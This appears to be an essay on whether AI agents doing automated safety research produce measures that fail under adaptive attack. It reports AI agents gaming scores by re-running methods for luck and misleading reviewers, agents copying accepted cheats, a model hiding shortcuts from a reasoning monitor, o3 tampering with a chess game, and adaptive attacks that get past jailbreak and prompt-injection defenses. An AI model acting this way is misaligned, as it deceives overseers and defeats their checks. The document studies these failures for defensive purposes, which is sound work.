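Twenty-eight people contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours to work on each idea. All had at least a year of experience in AI safety and a published paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the human ideas closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs.

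However, the people got one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents got about 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. An agent that gets a zero because one benchmark didn't improve can change its method and try again, so the comparison mostly measures the value of feedback. The best human idea for deception and the best agent method even shared a core mechanism, training the model to answer under pressure as it does when asked plainly.

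Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, telling the agents to implement each idea faithfully before moving on. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. The search was more varied at first, but within about 20 attempts the agents were converging on the same family of methods. Wen and colleagues found that different starting points helped a great deal, though theirs were deliberately vague and came with no instruction to implement anything.

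Throughout the study, the agents often converged on the same approaches, usually those favored in the published literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If that approach has a weakness that the benchmarks don't measure, nearly every method on the leaderboard probably shares it, and comparing them won't reveal it.

### How much of a winning score is luck

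Chen and colleagues point out that their winning scores are biased upward because each is the best of about 150 noisy measurements.

Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and each score has a normally distributed random error with a standard error of 3 points. The method with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error, which is on average 2.65 standard errors, so the method looks about 8 points better than it is. The bias would be 4.6 points with 10 methods and 9.7 with 1,000, so it grows slowly once the search is large.

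A standard error of 3 points is realistic for the average score here. Each benchmark has about 200 examples, so a model that gets three quarters of them right has a standard error of about 3 points on that benchmark. If the model started at one half, dividing its gain by the possible improvement doubles the error to 6 points, and averaging over four benchmarks brings it back to 3. Because all the methods are tested on the same examples, some of that error is shared and doesn't affect comparisons between them.

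The bias shrinks if the methods differ in true quality. If that quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top method wins mostly because it is good and only partly because it is lucky, and the inflation falls to about 2.3 points. Luck can't explain an 82% result on deception, but it could easily explain why one method sits a few places above another near the top of a leaderboard, or the modest differences between single runs that the researchers report when they remove parts of the agents' setup.

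Some agents exploited this effect deliberately. An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were re-runs of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten flagged methods copied the format of a benchmark in their training data, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer that approves methods. Some methods fell into more than one of these groups. One lucky re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no flagged method became a reported result. The 2.4% rate covers only cheating that left a trace in the agents' written reasoning or code.

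To check whether a method scored best by luck, researchers can measure it again on data that played no part in choosing it. The Petri results for the ten failures meet this condition, because the researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods before running Petri and did not use the Petri results to make any selection.

Retesting does not expose a method that scores well by exploiting a quirk of the benchmarks. If a few of the 150 methods do this, their top scores are not due to chance, and they will score well again on new questions of the same kind.

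### What a narrow score rewards

In an appendix to the study, Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents on prompt injection with a single benchmark as the score, instead of the three used in the main study. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on one of the two omitted benchmarks and made results on the other 11.9% worse.

The same method closed 69.4% of the gap on the benchmark that the main study used as its held-out test. Someone who ran only that test would have concluded that the method generalized very well. The test's only flaw was that it happened to resemble the benchmark the agents had worked on more than it resembled the other two. The researchers could see this only because they had the other two benchmarks.

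A repeat of the experiment on jailbreaks used three teams of agents, each working on a different benchmark. The agents proposed 1,188 methods, of which 453 reached training and scoring. Every team raised its score on its own benchmark, and in two teams the typical agent's best method closed more than two thirds of the gap. On three benchmarks that each team had not seen, the winning methods made almost no difference on average, improving results on one and worsening them on two.

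A model could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. A separate check rejected methods that made the model refuse harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

The same thing happened in a much larger experiment, in which twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten kinds of failure at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best method that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten dimensions, but it refused too many harmless requests. Every method that scored between those two failed the same check. The researchers had set up the test for excessive refusal in advance. Without it, the 48.0 method would have won, and no one could have seen the problem from its score.

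Using several benchmarks works better than using one, but the main runs also show signs of problems among the highest-ranked methods. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard and ran 100 Petri conversations with each. The table gives the average ratings, where lower is safer.

| | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
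| Method at the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method in the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard were already about as safe as those at the top. On deception, the audit detected no improvement as the agents moved from a middling method to the winning one, yet a developer who watched only the leaderboard would have seen steady progress throughout. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks may have provided all the useful signal they could, the small models may have had no more room to improve, or the gains may have continued too slowly to show up with four methods per failure. They did not run the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations.

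The two columns also differ in how well the benchmark score predicts the audit. On prompt injection, the winning method covered 86% of the distance from the original audit rating to a perfect 1, close to the 79% it closed on the benchmarks. On deception, it covered only 28%, against 82% on the benchmarks. Petri rates the worst moment in a conversation, so it is a stricter test, and the two scales aren't directly comparable. Still, a model with an average dishonesty rating of 5.7 out of 10 is not close to solving the problem, although the 82% benchmark result makes it look close.

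Benchmark scores and Petri audit results diverged most clearly on sycophancy. In an extra run, the agents could train only methods that an AI judge considered novel. The best novel method closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% for ordinary methods at the same stage. In the audit, however, it did worse than the winning ordinary method and was only slightly safer than the original model. On power seeking, the same restriction led to an equal benchmark score and a much better audit result. The problem was therefore that the agents couldn't tell from the score which of their new ideas were good, not that the ideas were new.

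### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a strong agent worked on a small, weak model. The reverse case, in which today's best model has to train a more capable successor, matters more for the future. Chen and colleagues began to test this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable. The early version had not received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

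In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic calls training on this set roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

That comparison favors the agent, partly because production training has to deal with many more behaviors than these ten. The agent was also directly optimizing its Petri score, which is what the 65% measures, so the audit is no longer the independent check it was in the main experiments. The researchers rejected methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware of being tested, which rules out two obvious ways to look safe. The result is still impressive for 60 hours of work, but it shows only that an agent can nearly match the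 production model on a known audit. Nobody has reported how the two models compare on an audit the agent had not optimized for.

### When the score stopped helping

Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team studies automated research, published three case studies in August 2026. In each, four to six Claude agents worked for typically about 16 hours and posted their results to a shared leaderboard. The team interrupted agents to ask what they were trying to achieve, and had another model judge how well the agents' goals matched what the researchers wanted.

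In one run, the agents taught a model artificial concepts, each a bundle of features such as a color, an animal and a shape. The score climbed steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The interruptions revealed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, another was optimizing directly for the held-out score, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping one would get a lucky result. None of this spoiled the outcome, but the researcher had missed it despite knowing the task well.

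The worst run asked agents to gather evidence for a blog post, with AI judges scoring the result. The agents soon found that the same text could score 3.0 one time and 5.75 another. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed because the agents were mostly resubmitting it in the hope of a higher score. The team asked them to try something new, changed the scoring, and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. A repeat with a different Claude model ended the same way. One agent that restarted with a fresh memory began collecting real data but gave up when it lost first place.

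In the best of the three runs, the agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behavior that appears only on a particular trigger) that would survive further training on random data. Safety researchers plant backdoors to study whether later training can remove unwanted behavior. The agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the score could no longer measure improvement. They then made harder tests for themselves, attacked their own backdoors with stronger versions of the retraining, and improved the method until it held up. When the team ran the task again, the new agents also noticed that the score was useless and built their own attacks.

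These agents broke their own work without being told to, which counts against the claim that agents lag at worst-case thinking. The Arcadia team explains this by saying that once the agents could no longer raise their score, they were free to pursue the purpose of the task. If that is right, the problems in the other runs came more from the score than from the agents.

A single task run twice can't establish this. The blog-post agents did not start doing better work when their efforts stopped affecting the score, although a lucky draw could still raise their score. The tasks also differed in how easily the agents could check their own progress. An agent can test whether a backdoor has survived retraining, but it has no comparable way to test whether a blog post is convincing. The tougher tests were also limited, because the backdoors only had to survive retraining on random data, which is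 easier than surviving a deliberate attempt to remove them.

### Which checks the gains survived

The agents' gains held outside their own benchmarks more often than not. A method that had only memorized what its benchmarks looked like would have been unlikely to do well on unseen benchmarks, on larger models and in open conversations. This is good evidence that the agents' work would make a model safer with ordinary users who aren't trying to break it.

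The checks also caught real problems: the narrow prompt-injection method, the runner-up that failed on code and the models that refused everything. The researchers found each one because they had a test that differed from the agents' score in the right way.

None of these checks involved an attacker who adapted to the method. The paper's 32 pages of appendices cover benchmarks, audits, ablations and cheating, but include no experiment in which anyone studied a finished method and then searched for inputs that would defeat it. The jailbreak benchmarks use fixed prompts. Petri comes closer, because its auditor can respond to what the model says within a conversation, but its instructions describe only the failure to look for, not the training method. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is another source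 of optimization pressure.

The researchers already had much of what such a test would require, including a write-up of every method detailed enough for someone else to reproduce it and an auditor that could hold a conversation. They could have given the auditor the write-up, let it use what it learned in one conversation in the next, and reported the worst result it found as well as the average.

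## Why measures that pass tests fail under optimization

Suppose the agents have finished their work on the chat model, and it now gives a harmful answer to 1 in every 10,000 prompts of the kind the benchmarks contain. A tester who draws such prompts at random will probably never see a failure. If each prompt fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n independent tests is

1 − (1 − p)^n

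The chance of seeing at least one failure is 9.5% in 1,000 tests, so the model passes all of them about 90% of the time. In 50,000 tests, the chance is 99.3%.

A clean result still limits how high the model's failure rate can be. By the rule of three, if n random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, where (1 − p)^n is the chance that a model with failure rate p passes all n tests. A thousand clean tests rule out rates above about 0.3% at that confidence level, which is thirty times the real rate here. Each benchmark in Chen and colleagues' study has about 200 examples, so even a perfect score on one would be consistent with a failure rate of 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

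This is useful if users write prompts like those in the sample. A million such prompts a day would produce about 100 harmful answers, and the developer can decide whether that is tolerable.

The bound does not apply to someone who searches for a prompt that works, because p depends on how they choose prompts as well as on the model. If they send only the one phrasing that works, p is 1.

### Why a search needs so few tries

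Suppose a model fails only when a prompt has four unusual features at once, and each feature appears independently in one prompt out of ten. The failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, so someone trying prompts at random needs 10,000 tries on average to find a failure. But if each feature slightly weakens the model's refusals, a searcher who notices this can find the features one at a time, at about ten tries each, or about 40 in total.

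Real searches are messier, but the searcher's advantage still comes from hints about which failed attempts were close. Without hints, a searcher does no better than a random tester. Good passwords are hard to guess, for example, because a login screen rejects a half-correct guess the same way it rejects a completely wrong one.

An attacker who has a copy of an image classifier has plenty of hints, because they can calculate which small changes to an image bring the classifier closer to a mistake. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, consider this guided search far stronger than random sampling. If 100,000 random samples near an image turn up a failure that the guided search missed, they take it as a sign that something is wrong with that search.

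The search can come from outside attackers, from further training, or from a capable model pursuing a goal. The evidence is much stronger for attackers than for the other two.

### Attackers against published defenses

The longest record of such failures comes from defenses against adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier mislabel them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes more than a decade of researchers proposing defenses and others breaking them.

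Athalye and colleagues studied nine defenses against images altered to fool a classifier, all accepted by a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven of them worked by obscuring the gradients that attackers use to find such images, in some cases without their designers intending it. The images still existed, but the usual search could no longer find them. Once the researchers found ways to recover useful gradients, they broke six of the defenses completely and one partly. On five of the seven, the classifier's accuracy on altered images fell to 5% or less.

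The defense that held up best, adversarial training, had a search built into it. Ordinary training picks the model settings θ that minimize the average error over the training images x:

minimize over θ: average over x of error(x, θ)

Adversarial training looks around each image for the small alteration δ that causes the largest error, and minimizes the average of those worst cases:

minimize over θ: average over x of [maximum over δ of error(x + δ, θ)]

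A classifier trained this way still got 47% of altered images right under attack. That is far from secure, but the attack didn't contradict any of its designers' claims. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, adversarial training also scales poorly to large models, doesn't protect against kinds of alteration it wasn't trained on, and lowers accuracy on normal images.

Having designers attack their own defenses before publishing them has not helped much. Nearly all of them did so by 2020, compared with about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all thirteen published defenses they examined, although almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The successful attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only well-known tools. The designers' usual mistake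 was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defense they had picked at the start, so they were not showing only their successes.

This limits what a simple instruction can achieve in automated research. An agent told to attack its own measure can comply by running a standard attack and reporting that the measure survived, which is what those thirteen teams did.

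### The same pattern in language models

The record for language models is shorter but looks similar. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks tailored to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, who broke every defense they tried. On a subset of cases used to compare the participants with an automated search, the participants together succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

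Three of the twelve defenses trained the model on examples of attacks, which is close to what Chen and colleagues' agents did to the chat model. These three did no better than the other nine. One had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96%, and attacks on another succeeded 100% of the time. Nasr and colleagues conclude, as the image researchers did, that training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect against new ones.

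Another defense relied partly on keeping a prompt secret from the attacker. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense and 95% of the time with full information, so secrecy provided some protection, but not much.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had a large computing budget and, in some tests, access that a member of the public wouldn't have. They wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not what resources that would take.

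*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller search to test ten defenses meant to stop an AI agent from obeying instructions hidden in the emails, reviews or files it reads. The attacker used a language model to revise each attempt for six rounds, and could see only whether an attempt worked, not which defense was running. This was enough to remove a good part of the apparent protection.

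The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded in fixed tests and under adaptive attack, so lower is better for the defender. The rows cover different models and benchmarks, so only the two figures within a row are worth comparing.

| Defense | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
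| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filters out hidden instructions | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filters out hidden instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |

Both studies tested PIGuard. It stopped every fixed attack in one test, let through 28% of attacks after six rounds of revision, and let through 71% when Nasr and colleagues' search also had access to the filter's confidence. The underlying models differed, so the search may not explain the whole gap. Still, a filter's failure rate means little without a description of who looked for failures and how hard they tried.

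The averages also don't show where the failures are, and an attacker who can choose when to attack will choose the situations where attacks succeed most often. Against PIGuard, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user had spelled out exactly what the agent should do, and 54% when the user had told it to follow whatever instructions a document contained.

PIGuard still cut the search's success rate almost in half, from 52% with no defense. But it also blocked a lot of harmless content, which made the agent much worse at its normal work.

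Some of the ten defenses largely held. CaMeL and ROPE track where each piece of information came from and stop untrusted text from triggering a consequential action, however the attacker words it, so they don't need to recognize malicious instructions. As with storing password hashes, the designer removes an assumption instead of defending it. The protection depends on somebody writing the rules correctly, and CaMeL, the most effective of the ten, also reduced the agent's usefulness the most on four of the five models.

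The most lopsided result comes from *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama Guard 3, a filter from Meta, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed set of direct harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. An adaptive attack succeeded 98% of the time without the filter and 97.9% of the time with it. A developer who saw only the first comparison would think the filter had removed nearly nine tenths of the problem.

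The filter did better against a second adaptive attack, lowering its success rate from 50% to 39.9%. The choice of model mattered more than the filter. Without a defense, the first adaptive attack succeeded 30% of the time on GLM-5.2 and 19% on Kimi K3. Le and colleagues were also promoting their own defense, which writes a new rule after each successful attack. It held the first attack to 17.8% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but nobody else has yet tried to break it.

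### What the record implies for automated researchers

People, many of them specialists, designed most of these defenses, and reviewers at good conferences accepted their papers. If agents are no better than people at worst-case thinking, they will produce fragile defenses too, and faster. A team of agents could produce a few dozen breakable defenses in a weekend, a number that took the field several years to publish.

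The evidence has gaps. Most of the defenses are academic proposals tested individually, while a company might run several at once alongside account bans and human review. Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters but didn't test a full commercial system. Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that fails, so the literature probably makes defenses look somewhat weaker than they are.

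None of these studies attacked a safety measure that automated researchers had made, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. The case against the agents' jailbreak training rests on its resemblance to methods designed by humans that failed. The resemblance is close, since both train a model on examples and then test it on fixed prompts, and I would be surprised if the agents' version held up much better.

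### Training against the measure

A training process is also a search. It repeatedly adjusts a model in whatever direction raises a score. If a safety measure contributes to the score, the score can rise because the model behaves better or because it gets past the measure, and training reinforces either change.

Google came across an example by accident. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to catch cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. The model kept taking shortcuts but discussed them much less. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

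Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more numbers from the model's safety card. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Anyone monitoring the run for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had risen.

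In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

Training clearly ruined a working measure in this case, but it is only one case. The run was small, didn't feed into any production model, and was compared with only one other run. Other evidence points the same way but adds little. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports, as an anecdotal observation, that agents found more complex and less detectable ways to cheat as the company scaled up their training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, because qualitative arguments still dominate the subject.

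Automated researchers can themselves apply optimization pressure to a measure, as Chen and colleagues' agents did when they had only one prompt-injection benchmark to work on.

### A model with a goal of its own

The third source of pressure is the model that the safety measure is supposed to restrain. This pressure can exist even if the automated researchers aren't scheming, because the restrained model may be a different system. Even without a secret agenda, that model may work around a filter or rule that keeps it from finishing a task.

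*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an older experiment that shows the basic behavior. Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they had no chance of beating. OpenAI's o3 never won a normal game, and in 88% of its runs it tampered with the game instead. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted this in 36% of its runs.

More recent models have done worse things in test scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents cases in which leading models sabotaged code, helped with fraud and mislabeled data. Other evidence is more encouraging. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Dragan and Popa say that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring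 in tests designed to tempt it, although on rare occasions during training it tried to game its grading.

The evidence so far concerns whether models misbehave, but the argument also depends on whether a model that wanted to get past a particular filter or monitor could find a way. The hacking and cryptography results suggest that models can, at least when they are told to attack and can see whether the attack worked. A model working on another task may get no such feedback, and one failed attempt might alert its developers. The evidence is weakest on this point, because none of these studies measured how often a model finds a hole in a safety measure while pursuing a different goal. This kind of failure could also have the worst consequences, since the model could be more capable than anyone who tested the measure.

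### Is a training process an adversary?

Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that the comparison with security is a mistake because machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security. He thinks raising a child is a better analogy for training a model, and nobody raises a child with a security mindset. During training there is usually no clever opponent looking for flaws in the method. A deployed model may meet hostile users, but that is a separate problem.

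In a later exchange, Pope argued that the mathematics that determines how a model responds to training isn't thinking about how to defeat anyone. He agreed that a misaligned model would be thinking about how to defeat people, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate. But he saw preventing such a model as an ordinary research problem on which the field had made enormous progress, because large models increasingly infer what people mean from limited instructions.

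The reply to Pope is that although training is neutral, it searches through possible models for one that scores well, and the choice of score and data determines what kind of model it finds. If most choices lead to a model with goals nobody wanted, whoever makes the choice has to think hard about how each one could go wrong, even though nothing is working against them yet. Pope expects far fewer choices to lead to such a model.

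So the disagreement is about how often training produces a misaligned model, which nobody has measured well. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* gives the reply some support. Its experiments used 8,993 artificial tasks in which a model could cheat for a higher score. After training on cheating that did little harm, the model also cheated much more often on tasks where the harm was serious. A small mistake in what the training rewards can therefore lead to more harmful cheating. But the researchers deliberately trained the model to cheat, so the experiments can't show how often that mistake happens in ordinary training.

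In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris distinguishes the risk of training a misaligned model from the risk such a model poses once it exists. He points out that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model during training, does not search for models that would kill people. If half of the models it might find were aligned, the developer would have an even chance of getting a good one, and terrible models that training never finds would not matter. Once a misaligned model exists, however, blocking some of its strategies achieves very little if it can use the others.

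I think this is mostly right, but the Google run doesn't fit either half. Nothing in it was hostile, yet the monitor failed much as it would have against someone trying to fool it. The penalty favored reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts, so training produced that kind of reasoning. Whether something counts as an adversary seems less important than whether anything scores higher, or gets more of what it wants, when the measure fails.

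### Which measures have to hold in the worst case

That test sorts the ten failures in Chen and colleagues' study fairly well. Outsiders gain when a defense against jailbreaks, prompt injection or privacy violations fails. On a public chat model, these defenses have to meet a worst-case requirement.

Users don't usually gain from hallucination, concealed uncertainty or social bias, such as when a model invents a figure in a summary, so they have little reason to search for prompts that cause these failures. A fix that fails on 1 prompt in 10,000 would be excellent, and random testing is the right way to check it. Agents can therefore do useful work on these problems with the scores they already have. The same applies to sycophancy unless somebody trains the model on user approval, which rewards flattery.

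The standard that measures against reward hacking, deception and power seeking should meet depends on the model. For a small chat model that answers one question at a time, the average rate of these behaviors is probably what matters. A capable agent that works for days on a hard task has more opportunities to find a loophole and more to gain from one, so measures meant to restrain it have to meet a stricter standard than a low average rate.

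Even the stricter standard covers only what a searcher can find. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested but still recommend filters as a limited part of a broader defense, because filters stop careless and opportunistic attackers.

The standard a measure must meet can also change after testing. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may work well for months while developers use it only to observe the model. If another team then adds the monitor's verdict to the training score, the earlier test results no longer apply, even though the monitor itself hasn't changed.

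## Why reviewers may miss the weakness

Premise 5 of the argument is that reviewers don't break fragile safety measures before anyone relies on them. If they did, the measures would do little harm.

Suppose a reviewer receives the write-up of the chat model's new jailbreak training. She checks that the arithmetic is right, that the agents kept the test prompts out of the training data, and that the comparison with the original model is fair. All of this is in order, but the model still gives a harmful answer when a request is phrased in a way that nobody tested. Since everything in the paper is correct, she would have to think of that attack herself to notice the weakness.

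Conference reviewers read and accepted the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke by attacking them. Premise 5 is therefore much stronger when reviewers only read the work than when they also attack it. AI reviewers have trouble noticing missing material too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no AI reviewer caught were all omissions.

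Access to the logs and code, as well as the paper, helps a reviewer find flaws. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model check research by two automated systems for flaws such as reporting whichever experiments did best on the test data. The model was right 51% of the time, close to chance, when it saw only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. A reviewer could see from the logs that the agents had tried no attacks, but would still have to work out which attack would have succeeded.

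### What human judgment gets wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue for premise 5 at length. They start with how well people can judge different kinds of research. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear test of success, while a fuzzy task has none and experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down the rule they used. Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks that have no clear test and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise.

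Deciding whether a defense has faced a serious enough attack seems to be one of these tasks. There is no rule for when to stop looking for stronger attacks, and people tend to stop too early, like most of the designers whose defenses Tramèr and colleagues broke.

Training could make this bias more harmful. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages only the errors people notice. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 wrong figures and 100 missing attacks, and reviewers catch 90 of the wrong figures but only 10 of the missing attacks. If training eliminates everything the reviewers catch, 10 wrong figures and 90 missing attacks remain. The papers now have half as many errors, but reviewers find few of the remaining ones, so the work looks much more reliable than it is. Whenever reviewers catch one kind of error more often than another, this kind of training leaves a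 larger share of the errors they tend to miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't, and that reviewers have therefore never learned to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent saves a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py. The model may see the file name and realize it is being tested. This is easy to fix, but few reviewers would think to check file names.

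Bowkis and colleagues expect that alignment solutions for much more capable systems may eventually depend on arguments that people can't follow at all. The methods in Chen and colleagues' study don't yet pose that problem, because they are training recipes that a specialist can read.

The paper presents an argument but no new experiments, and it says that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch. Its claim that agents' errors will be harder to spot than human ones is still a prediction. But Premise 5 doesn't depend on it, because reviewers have already missed serious weaknesses in defenses designed by people.

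Chen and colleagues reply that flawed human judgment matters less in their study because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works. Such benchmarks do stop an agent from winning approval by writing persuasively, but somebody still has to judge whether they cover what an attacker would do. The study's single-benchmark run on prompt injection shows that even a held-out test can miss a method's weakness.

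### More work than anyone can read

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field and told them to make progress and not stop. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. A few weeks later, the agents had produced material for 45 papers, including 22 complete drafts, and the researchers estimated that a full review would take them months.

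The part of the work checked so far contains no known major scientific error, so the agents were not simply producing plausible nonsense. However, the work was in optimization theory and physical science, where nobody is trying to make a result fail. Some of the results also have computer-checked proofs, which a jailbreak defense can't easily have.

A reviewer with a long queue will probably start by checking what is written in the paper. Inventing attacks takes longer and has no clear stopping point, so it is the easiest part of the review to skip. Reading the agents' logs instead also takes time, and an Arcadia Impact researcher who knew the task well still missed what several agents were doing.

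### Whether agent reviewers share blind spots

An obvious way to deal with the volume is to have agents review the work. Ten reviewers are worth ten separate opinions only if their errors are unrelated. If r is the average correlation between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent reviewers that n reviewers are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When r is 0, ten reviewers count as ten. When r is 1, they all make the same mistakes and count as one.

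*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for language models that had to pick the better of two responses. Leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. The three were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)). Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of models from the same company. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones helped more, raising the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes.

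Other studies also find that models tend to make the same mistakes. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes when judging whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between four and six votes. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's.

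Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after adjusting for accuracy. More capable reviewers make fewer mistakes overall, so they could still share fewer mistakes in total, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right.

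None of these judges had to think of an attack on a safety measure, so their correlations are only a rough guide. Still, if one agent fails to think of an attack, a similar agent will probably miss it too. Chen and colleagues' agents, for example, often converged on the same methods.

Agents can also influence each other directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Vaid forbade them to write code just to pass the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated anyway. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of past submissions, each marked accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

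Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats. Then 172 agents saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 59 of them cheated too.

These results apply only partly to reviewers. The agents that copied the cheats were doing the work, not reviewing it, and the one reviewer did very well. It ran on the same model as the agents it was checking, so a model can recognize a trick in someone else's code that it might use itself. The effect of the "accepted" label is more worrying for review, because agents often gave the label as their reason for copying. An agent that can see earlier reviewers' approval of a paper might be swayed in the same way, but Vaid didn't test this.

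The 94% figure also comes from a narrow set of experiments. All the tasks were coding problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Detected cheating was also rare among Chen and colleagues' agents, although they could read each other's code. The AI reviewer's near-perfect record of catching cheats is little evidence that it would notice a fragile safety measure, because it could find the cheats by reading the code, but to notice fragility it may have to think of an attack that was never tested.

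### Ten favorable studies

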